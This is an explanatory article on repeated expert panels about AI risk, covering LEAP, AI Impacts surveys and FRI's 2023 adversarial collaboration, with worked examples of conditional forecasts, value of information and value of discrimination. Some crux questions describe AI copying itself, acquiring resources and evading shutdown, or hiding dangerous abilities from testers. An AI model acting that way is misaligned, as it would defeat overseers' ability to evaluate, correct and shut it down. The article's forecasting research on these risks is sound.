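# Repeated expert panels on AI: do answered questions change views of the risk?

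## What a standing panel of AI experts is, and why the same people are asked again

A standing expert panel is a fixed group of people whom researchers survey repeatedly so they can compare each person's answers over time. Each round of the survey is called a wave. Economists have followed households this way since the 1960s. The main example in research on artificial intelligence is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people predict events, has run it since June 2025. LEAP's members forecast what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what it will change.

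Computer scientists, economists and experienced forecasters hold very different views of how dangerous AI is. Some of the difference seems to depend on questions that time will settle, such as how soon AI systems will take over the work of AI research and whether they will cause a serious accident before then. A standing panel can help show whether people who disagreed about the danger change their estimates once one of these questions is answered.

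An everyday example makes the vocabulary easier to learn. A couple want to know whether their old car will still run in five years, when their daughter finishes school. The woman puts the chance at 80% and the man puts it at 30%. Each number is a forecast, a probability attached to a stated event. Whether the car lasts five years is their ultimate question, the distant one they care about. A mechanic will inspect the car on Friday, and both think it matters a lot whether rust has reached the frame. That is a crux, a nearer question whose answer they expect to change their forecasts on the ultimate one. Before Friday, each writes down two conditional forecasts. She would drop to 40% if the frame has rusted and rise to 90% if it is sound, while he would drop to 20% or rise to 60%. On Friday the mechanic reports that the frame is sound. This is the resolution, which settles the crux by a test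 they had agreed on beforehand.

On Saturday she says 90%. He says 30%, as before.

By his own account he should have doubled his number. His expected update was 30 percentage points and his realized update was zero. Perhaps he has started to worry about the gearbox, doesn't trust the mechanic, or never thought hard about the 60%. The mismatch was visible only because somebody had kept his earlier numbers and asked him again.

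The ultimate question about AI is usually whether it will cause human extinction, or some comparable catastrophe, by 2100. In 2022 FRI put that question to AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Discussion between the two groups barely changed either figure.

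Events might close such a gap if argument does not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises governments to choose triggers in advance, such as AI systems becoming able to finish multiweek software projects on their own, and to revise slow-progress assumptions when a trigger is met. Such a trigger is very close to a crux. But Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so one more piece of shared data may not bring experts together.

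### Why surveys of new people leave the question open

The best-known surveys of AI researchers draw a new sample each time. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has put nearly the same questions to researchers who have published machine-learning papers in several rounds since 2016. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

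That year was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round. In the 2023 round, about fourteen months later, it was 2047. Between the last two rounds, the answer to a related question, when machines could take over every occupation, moved from 2164 to 2116.

The people who answered in 2023 were mostly not the people who had answered in 2022, so the difference between the two surveys does not by itself show that researchers changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, though many probably did. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those contacted.

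A change in who answers a survey can by itself move the median a long way. Suppose some researchers in a field expect human-level AI in 2040, the rest expect it in 2070, and none of them change their minds. If 45% of this year's respondents expect 2040, the median is 2070. If that share rises to 55% next year, the median drops to 2040. The averaged curves that AI Impacts uses shift less abruptly than a plain median, but they also move when the mix of respondents changes.

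Grace and colleagues checked for this problem. Where they looked, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the widening from two venues to six explains little of the shift. Question wording doesn't explain it either. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The fixed-years format always produces later dates, and in 2023 it put human-level AI 34 years away, compared with 17 years in the other format. Even the 34-year forecast is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. It seems safe to say that opinion in the field moved, but these checks can't establish which individuals moved, by how much, or in response to what.

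The answers about danger are even harder to interpret, because they hardly changed. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and a 10% chance on a variant that named human inability to control AI as the cause. The means also barely changed, though only 149 and 162 people answered these two questions in 2022. On a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median could have stayed the same because nobody reconsidered, or because a fifth of the researchers grew more worried and another fifth grew calmer. If the same people had brought their forecast dates forward by thirteen years without changing their risk estimates, that would be important evidence that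 the two beliefs are only loosely connected. The surveys used two separate samples, so they only hint at this.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led all four, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2047 date as the figure from the latest large expert survey. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, about 35% had chosen slower progress as the pace that would make them most optimistic. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2023 question offered no option of stopping, and they don't show how many researchers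 changed their views.

A panel's organisers can restrict a comparison to matched respondents, the people who answered the same question in both of the waves being compared, so that any change comes from people changing their answers and not from different people responding. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that two earlier studies in AI research went back and matched some later respondents to the answers they had given in the 2016 survey. They describe LEAP as the first continuous panel of AI experts.

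Asking the same people again has drawbacks. Members drop out (attrition), and the habit of answering such questions may itself change their answers (panel conditioning). A fixed panel also becomes less representative of the field over time. Someone who enters the field in 2027 could appear in a fresh sample of that year's authors but not in a panel recruited in 2025. A fresh sample is therefore still better for finding out what AI researchers think in a given year.

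### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Murphy and colleagues set up LEAP to collect precise, checkable forecasts from the kind of experts policymakers would be likely to consult. Craig Falls and Open Philanthropy funded it, with Open Philanthropy recommending a two-year grant of $1,071,000 as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. FRI plans to survey the panel monthly for at least three years and to start repeating old questions in the second year.

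Panel members fall into three groups. The counts below include everyone who completed at least one of the first three waves, so fewer people answer any given wave.

| Group | Members | Who they are | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in the AI industry, 68 economists | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | People with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly geopolitical | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
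| Public | 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants from FRI's earlier studies, weighted to match the U.S. population | $8 | 29 minutes |

The superforecasters get half the experts' fee and spend twice as long on the work.

FRI drew its experts from lists of highly cited authors, writers of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models, and staff at policy institutes. It also let invitees recommend others. The respondents differ from the people FRI set out to represent in ways that bear on views of risk. About 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about extinction from AI, compared with 14% of the target group. Employees of the top AI labs made up only 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the target group. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this and say that their headline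 results barely change. That is reassuring about averages in a single wave, but weighting helps less with changes of mind, because it assumes that the lab employees who stayed away would have revised their views in the same way as the few who joined.

Each survey contains five or six questions, and the topic changes from wave to wave. The first wave covered AI progress in general, the second scientific discovery, and the third adoption and social effects. Later waves covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, and AI research itself. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about eleven months after the launch, so there has been roughly one wave every six weeks.

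Panelists answer in one of three formats, including probabilities and quantiles, depending on the question. For a yes-or-no event, they give a probability. The second wave, for instance, asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by certain dates. For a quantity, they usually give quantiles, which are values that they think the true figure has a stated chance of falling below. For example, the median expert entries for the share of U.S. work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28% at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panelist who enters those values sees a one in four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one in four chance that it will exceed 28%. Quantiles let the researchers notice when a panelist becomes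 more certain without changing the middle value, which a single number would not show.

In the third format, experts give a plain estimate. One such question was what share of LEAP's own experts will agree, at the end of 2030, that a given weakness is a serious limitation of the best AI systems. The panel supplies both the forecast and the resolution, which is useful for matters that no public statistic covers, but the question can resolve only if the panel lasts longer than the three years FRI has promised.

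Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Expert rationales average 92 words, and all the groups together wrote 1.7 million words over the first three waves. When a forecast doesn't change after a crux is resolved, these texts may be more useful than the forecasts themselves because they could reveal another reason behind it.

FRI adds prizes for accuracy. It calculates them with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they truly believe. AI Impacts instead offered its 2023 respondents a flat $50. FRI's prizes can reward honesty only on questions that resolve while someone is still there to pay, so for forecasts about 2100, panelists' care and candour depend on goodwill.

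The panel first repeated a question in its eighth wave. Panelists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, nine months after they had first done so, and on average they raised their estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by the breadth of their impact, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Good and bad effects count equally on the scale, so a panelist can give a higher rating without becoming more worried.

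## Choosing crux questions and recording the expected change in advance

The man with the old car wrote down his conditional forecasts before the mechanic reported, so it was clear afterward that he had failed to update. A panel needs the same record for events in AI, so its organizers have to guess well in advance which events are worth asking about.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that crux questions are hard to choose because forecasters of extreme risks get feedback on their accuracy very slowly and good near-term proxies for the outcome are difficult to find. FRI has looked for better proxies in two projects. Organisers collect candidate questions that will resolve within a few years. Each panelist gives the probability that a candidate will resolve yes, plus a forecast of the risk conditional on each answer. The organisers use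 these numbers to score the candidates, keep the highest-scoring ones, and record everyone's forecasts with the date.

### Forecasts that fit together

Write p for a panelist's present forecast on the ultimate question and c for the probability that the crux resolves yes. Write p₁ for the forecast the panelist would hold after a yes, and p₀ for the one after a no. These four numbers have to satisfy

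p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Today's forecast should be the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who expects, on average, to be more worried next year has a reason to be more worried now.

The couple with the old car never stated how likely they thought the rust was, but we can work it out from the rule. The woman was at 80% and would move to 40% or 90%, so she must have put the chance of rust at 20%. The man was at 30% and would move to 20% or 60%, so he must have put it at 75%.

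Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report that FRI published in 2024, give two examples with realistic numbers for AI. One person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and gives some crux a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would be good news and bring the forecast down to 6.2%, while a no would push it up to 29.7%. The other person starts at 1% and also gives the crux a 20% chance, but here a yes is bad news. It would raise the forecast to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Both sets of numbers average back to where they started:

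- 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25.0%
- 0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1.0%

A panel therefore has to record an expected update as two numbers, one for each answer. For the person whose forecast is 25%, these are a fall of 18.8 percentage points and a rise of 4.7. A single "expected change" would be useless, because the average of the two numbers, weighted by the probability of each answer, is zero for every coherent forecaster.

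The rule also limits how much a person with a low forecast can expect to move. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% sees a 10% chance of ending up at 1%. That possibility accounts for the whole 0.1% (0.10 × 1%), so the skeptic's forecast would have to be zero in the other 90% of cases. If the skeptic sees more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%, the forecasts are inconsistent. In general, a panelist's forecast after a yes cannot exceed their current forecast divided by the chance of a yes (p/c), and survey software could check this before the panelist leaves the page.

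One of FRI's participants discovered the rule by accident. This skeptic put the risk at 0.000001% and said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events of the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward. The participant then realized that the forecast must already be too low, multiplied it by ten, and later raised it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

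### Value of information: scoring a crux for one person

Value of information (VOI) measures how much of a panelist's uncertainty about the ultimate question they expect to lose by learning the answer to the crux. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. VOI is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

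VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

The table works this out for the two people above, with logarithms to base 10, which reproduce FRI's published figures.

| | Person at 25% | Person at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux resolves yes | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.2442 | 0.02432 |
| Average entropy after the answer | 0.2315 | 0.02205 |
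| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.00227 |
| VOI as a share of entropy now | 5.2% | 9.3% |

The crux of the person at 25% has a VOI more than five times that of the person at 1%, mainly because the person at 1% is already nearly sure of the answer and so has far less uncertainty to lose. To compare people, Rosenberg and colleagues divide each VOI by the highest VOI any question could have for that person, which is the VOI of a perfect oracle and equals H(p). By this measure, the crux of the person at 1% is better.

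The two examples illustrate a finding from the team's 2023 study, in which the most informative question was worth 5.29% of an oracle for the median concerned participant and 9.53% for the median skeptic. (The table differs slightly because of rounding in the inputs.) Even after learning the answer to their most informative question, the median participant in each group would still have more than 90% of their uncertainty.

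FRI uses logarithms because many forecasters revise their estimates at the low end of the scale, where a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a change from 15% to 18%. Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), also give more weight to changes in small probabilities. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is slightly larger than the step from 25% to 75%.

### Value of discrimination: scoring a crux for two people

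The answer to a crux question can change two people's views and still leave them as far apart as before. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer will narrow or widen the gap between them on average.

The car couple start 50 points apart. They will be at 40% and 20% if the frame has rusted and at 90% and 60% if it is sound, so the gap will shrink to 20 or 30 points. They can expect it to shrink only because they disagree about how likely rust is. If both had put the chance of rust at 50% and kept the same conditional forecasts, they would have started at 65% and 40%. Their 25-point gap would then have been equally likely to become 20 or 30 points, which averages 25.

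If two people agree on how likely each answer to a crux question is, they have no reason to expect the answer to bring their forecasts closer in percentage points. Each person's possible forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to their current forecast, so the difference between the two people's forecasts also averages to its current value. Someone looking for questions that might reconcile two camps should start with those whose answers the camps predict differently.

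FRI's formula has the same structure but measures the gap differently. For forecasts a and b, the gap is

G(a, b) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

which is what each person would gain in accuracy, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's view if the other were right, added together. (FRI writes it as the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, and a little algebra reduces that to the product above.) VOD is then

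VOD = G now − [m × G after a yes + (1 − m) × G after a no]

The weight m is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. To get it, FRI converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean, and converts the result back to a probability. A positive VOD means the pair should end up closer together (a convergent crux), and a negative one means they should end up further apart (a divergent crux).

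Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, puts the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, who is concerned, puts it at 22.9%. The crux is whether testers will find by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Blake gives this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, so m is 22.17%. A yes would move their risk estimates to 0.22% and 30.5%, and a no would move them to 0.196% and 19.4%. With base-10 logarithms, G is about 0.493 now, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The average afterwards, weighted by m, is 0.466, about 5.35% lower than now.

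Applying that 5.35% to the gap of 22.7 percentage points gives FRI's headline reduction of about 1.2 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 1.0 point. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain, and this was the median result for the best convergent question FRI found.

Blake's view would hardly change whatever the answer. Nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried after a no, and from m being lower than Yael's own 31.5%. Using Yael's own numbers, the expected narrowing is zero.

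### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change each person's view. FRI ran one in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the XPT. It recruited eleven skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. It then recruited eleven concerned participants (AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field) whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

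The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is broader than the XPT's extinction question.

The skeptics began with background reading on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other camp, in which each summarised the other's view and then proposed cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. The rest of the discussion was on a private forum. Over the eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

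The calls and the forum produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the FRI team turned around eleven of the most promising into proper questions, 33 in all, and asked for quick forecasts, with about ten minutes for each. In a slower round, participants spent about an hour on each of four questions, some of them fuller versions of promising quick ones, and wrote out their reasons.

The two camps ended nearly where they had begun:

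| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six credited the reaction of politicians and the public to AI in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, which had nothing to do with the other camp's arguments. One of these three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one found that the extinction of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared was a less bleak precedent than expected, one shifted some weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, and one gave no reason.

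Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth skeptic's forecast rose only because the original contained a typo. One skeptic who nearly tripled their estimate, from 0.4% to 1.1%, worried about a period in which AI systems gain control over people but are not yet clearly superior. A panel that tracks individuals should probably ask people to confirm any forecast below 1%, since an extra zero is easy to type.

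Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since in a survey at the end each camp could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. The camps were also closer on distant outcomes. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the median skeptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. They differed mainly on timing, with the concerned participants placing most of the danger before 2100. That limits how much any question resolving by 2030 could bring them together.

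Small changes of mind are common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

In December 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* published *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, a peer-reviewed article from the project with two new co-authors. According to its subtitle, the article explores "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reproduces the title page.

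### Which questions scored well

The next table shows a selection of the 37 questions. The two VOI columns give each camp's median score as a share of the maximum possible. The last column gives the median VOD over all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, also as a share of the maximum. A minus sign means that the answer would tend to widen the pair's disagreement. All the questions resolve by about 2030 except the one on world growth.

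| Question | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
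| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% | 2.01% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| U.S. economic growth averages 4% or more | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| The U.S. government requires testing before deployment | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.03% |
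| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

Each camp's best question for 2030 asks whether people like its own members will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants reasoned that if colleagues they trust have moved by 2030, something must have happened to move them, and doubt that participants were deferring to those colleagues. Such a question is an awkward crux for a standing panel because it postpones deciding what would count as evidence. If the trusted colleagues sit on the same panel, they may also all be waiting for one another to change their minds.

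The concerned camp cared most about progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics cared about lethal technology and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Many of them thought that killing every human would be extremely hard, so they gave more weight to evidence that a means of doing it existed than to theory.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp, including the ones on U.S. growth and mandatory testing. Several participants pointed out that the U.S. economy had grown by about 4% a year in earlier booms, and others saw no link between growth and catastrophe. Both camps considered "instrumental convergence" important, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals will all pursue things like resources and self-preservation, but a question about it also scored zero. The question required four peer-reviewed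 demonstrations, and some participants thought those would be easy to produce whatever the real danger was.

The question about 15% world growth was highly informative for concerned participants, but they disagreed about what a yes would mean. A participant with the alias Vincent put the chance of such growth at 35%. Vincent's risk estimate would rise to 60% if it happened and fall to 13.9% if it didn't, on the reasoning that an AI able to transform the economy could also be dangerous. Stella put the chance at 52%, and her risk estimate would be 1% after a yes and 19.8% after a no, because she thought such growth would show that people had learned to control these systems. Across both camps, ten people would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change. If a panel recorded only that this crux "matters", it could not tell afterwards who had moved in the direction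 they predicted.

The question of whether alignment researchers will change their minds shows that the best question for one camp can also be the worst for bringing the camps to agreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would drop to 15% after a yes or rise to 33.8% after a no. Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move after either answer. Riley gave a yes a 20% chance, and Claire gave it 1%. Because Claire thinks a yes is so unlikely, the compromise weight favours a no, which would make Riley more worried. By FRI's measure, the gap between them therefore grows from 30 points to about 33.

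### The replication question

The best convergent crux concerned METR, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous and whose evaluation team was called ARC Evals at the time of the study. The question is whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The evidence has to come from real conditions or from tests that closely simulate them. If testers disagree, a panel of experts decides what most of them believe.

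A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that the third ability could be interpreted as either an easy task or a much harder one that would take a team of human engineers.

The median concerned participant put the probability of a yes at 25%, with a range from 3% to 60%. The median skeptic put it at 1%, and eight of the eleven skeptics put it at 4% or lower. This question, in its quick or its slow version, was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, in large part because of the disagreement about its probability. The runner-up was strongest for seven.

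If the answer were yes, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. In the quick version, which was worded slightly differently, the median estimate after a yes was only 0.25%. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, because in Kim's view a self-copying AI at large by 2030 would make the next 70 years dangerous. James, also a skeptic, would not be impressed, arguing that the abilities might be present "only barely" and that a yes would push people to improve their safeguards.

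Concerned participants were more divided. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points after a yes, but two would lower them substantially. One of the two, Ume, would go from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would hide them, so a system that displayed them to testers would most likely be well-behaved.

Both camps thought no was the more likely answer. After a no, the median concerned participant would be at 22.8%, down from 25% at the start, and the median skeptic would still be at about 0.1%. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% would hide a change of about two points. To test fairly whether people update as they said they would, a panel needs some cruxes where the more likely answer would also change their forecasts.

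### Red flags

Value of information (VOI) multiplies the size of an update by its probability, so a question can score low even if one unlikely answer would greatly change a person's view. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an answer a red flag if it would raise the risk estimate and a green flag if it would lower it.

One red flag for skeptics was a pair of AI disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second, within three years, ten times as large. This would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave it only a 0.25% chance of happening, so the question has almost no value of information (VOI). The clearest green flag for concerned participants was an in-principle solution to the alignment problem, which would lower their median estimate from 25% to 2%. They gave it a 5% chance.

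Whether a question is a crux or a red flag depends on whose probability is used to calculate its VOI. FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI for the replication question using their own conditional forecasts but the concerned camp's probability that it would resolve yes. The median VOI rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second place on the skeptics' list. If the concerned camp is right about where AI is heading, the skeptics will update much more than they expect.

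A panel should therefore keep a separate list of red flags. Asking about them every few months is not worth the survey time. But the panel must record its conditional forecasts, because if a red-flag event happens, nobody will be able to reconstruct what the panelists would have said beforehand.

### Better candidates through interviews

In the 2023 study, the participants did most of the brainstorming. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a more structured way of finding candidate questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and asked each to build a tree, a simplified network of questions in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of the next. The interviews yielded 75 questions.

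Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts on extinction from AI by 2100, from which the team calculated VOI. For comparison, the team used the most active AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average question from the trees resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). This is good evidence that popular questions are poor cruxes, but weaker evidence that the new ones are good, because nine times a very small number can still be small, and the eight people who did the scoring shared one professional background. Since August 2024, anyone has been able to forecast ten of the questions on the *Conditional Trees* (2024) page of Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

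Trees also help when people break down the future differently, a problem that a list of separate cruxes doesn't address. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* cites FRI's 2023 study as an example of comparing people through many conditional forecasts on one ultimate question. Alternatively, it describes using someone else's whole breakdown of the problem with your own probabilities to see what forecast comes out.

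### Weak points, and the price of fixing them

FRI never asked its 2023 participants what they would think after a no. It asked for p, c and p₁ and then solved the averaging rule for the missing number:

p₀ = (p − c × p₁) / (1 − c)

This saves time, but it can magnify small errors. Suppose someone at 25% gives a crux an 80% chance of resolving yes. If they write 24% for their forecast after a yes, the formula gives 29% after a no. If they write 26%, it gives 21%. A two-point change in one answer moves the other by eight points, so that a no lowers the person's forecast instead of raising it. Any drift in their overall risk estimate between the day they gave p and the day they gave p₁ also affects p₀.

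Filling in the number also automatically makes most forecasts coherent, which removes the best check on whether people had thought about them. Only impossible results can still be caught. In 647 sets of forecasts, FRI found six with impossible results that the participant declined to revise or failed to fix. It discarded these and seven more that implied exactly 0% or 100%. Four of the thirteen came from the question about superforecasters changing their minds, which was also the skeptics' best question.

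The published medians can't show whether forecasts are coherent, because each median belongs to a different person and the rule applies only to an individual's forecasts. For the replication question, for example, the concerned camp's medians are 25% now, 25% after a yes and 22.8% after a no, which cannot average to 25%.

Forecasts also depended on how long participants had to think. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about the pair of AI disasters, their median forecast given a yes was 37%. After an hour it was 17%, so a yes had gone from raising their forecast to lowering it. Individual answers ran from 6% to 90%. Conditional forecasts this unstable can make a person look inconsistent later, when the original number was only a rough guess.

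The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also did not ask how cruxes combine. It notes that if METR finds power-seeking AI, AI is also more likely to be writing and deploying new AI. Learning the second fact after the first would then teach people less than learning it alone, so adding up the value of information (VOI) of several questions would not show how much the whole list would explain.

The sample was also very small. The team resampled the participants into thousands of groups of eleven to test whether the rankings were stable. The concerned camp's top two questions held up well. Among skeptics, the top question beat each rival in about 75% of the samples, and the order of many of the other questions was mostly noise.

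The small number of experts is the easiest of these problems to solve, since LEAP has more than 300. The other fixes take up panelists' time. The 2023 format requires two numbers for each crux beyond the overall risk estimate, and asking for the risk forecast if the answer is no adds a third. If each number takes two minutes, the extra question adds ten minutes for a set of five cruxes, on top of a LEAP survey that takes the median expert 44 minutes. At LEAP's present rate of pay, those ten minutes would cost about $38 per expert.

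Asking about cruxes in pairs takes far more time and money. For each pair, a panelist gives five new numbers: the chance that both resolve yes, and a risk estimate for each of the four combinations of answers. Five cruxes make ten pairs, so each expert would give fifty numbers, which would take 100 minutes and cost about $380. All 33 of FRI's quick questions would make 528 pairs.

A panel could instead give each expert one pair at random. That would bring the time back to ten minutes, and if all 339 LEAP experts took part, about 34 would answer each of the ten pairs. The answers would show roughly how much the cruxes overlap for the group, but would cover only one pair for each person. Organisers who care most about individual changes of mind would do better to ask everyone about the two or three pairs that are obviously related, such as self-replication and AI that writes its own successors.

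## Wording questions so that they resolve clearly and can be asked again

A conditional forecast is worth recording only if the organisers can later tell whether the condition came true. In a repeated panel, the wording must also mean the same thing to the same person a year later, which is harder to achieve. Otherwise, a change in someone's answer may only reflect a different reading of the question.

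A question needs at least a date and a source that will report the outcome, and a yes-or-no question also needs a threshold. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains, asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Murphy and colleagues also explain what FRI will do if the source fails. If Epoch AI publishes no credible score, FRI will decide the answer with the help of at least three experts from outside the panel. If Epoch AI alters the problems, apart from adding a harder fourth tier, FRI will pay for a test on the set as it stood in April 2025.

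Epoch AI did alter them. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version that addresses errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and five removals among the original 300 problems in the three tiers that LEAP's question covers. FRI's rule makes no exception for corrections, so read literally it now requires testing models on the faulty set. If every error had been a wrong answer in the key, a flawless solver would score about 57% on that set, below the median expert's forecast of 75% for 2030. Some of the errors were probably milder. A better rule would allow the source's corrections and exclude only new or harder problems. FRI could also ask about both versions in one wave to link later answers to earlier ones.

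The background information shown with a question can also affect forecasts. In the third wave, FRI told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of U.S. work hours. That figure came from an early version of a paper, and the midpoint of the range in a later version is 4.1%. If FRI repeats the question with 4.1%, some forecasts may rise because the starting point is higher. FRI could measure this effect by showing each figure to a random half of the panel.

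The format of the answer can matter more than the wording of the question. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the survey asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed some familiar risks for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. One of LEAP's researchers thinks this problem is specific to tiny probabilities. He may be right, but tiny probabilities come up in the ultimate question of a risk panel. If a panel switched formats between waves, its estimates could change enormously even though nobody had changed their mind.

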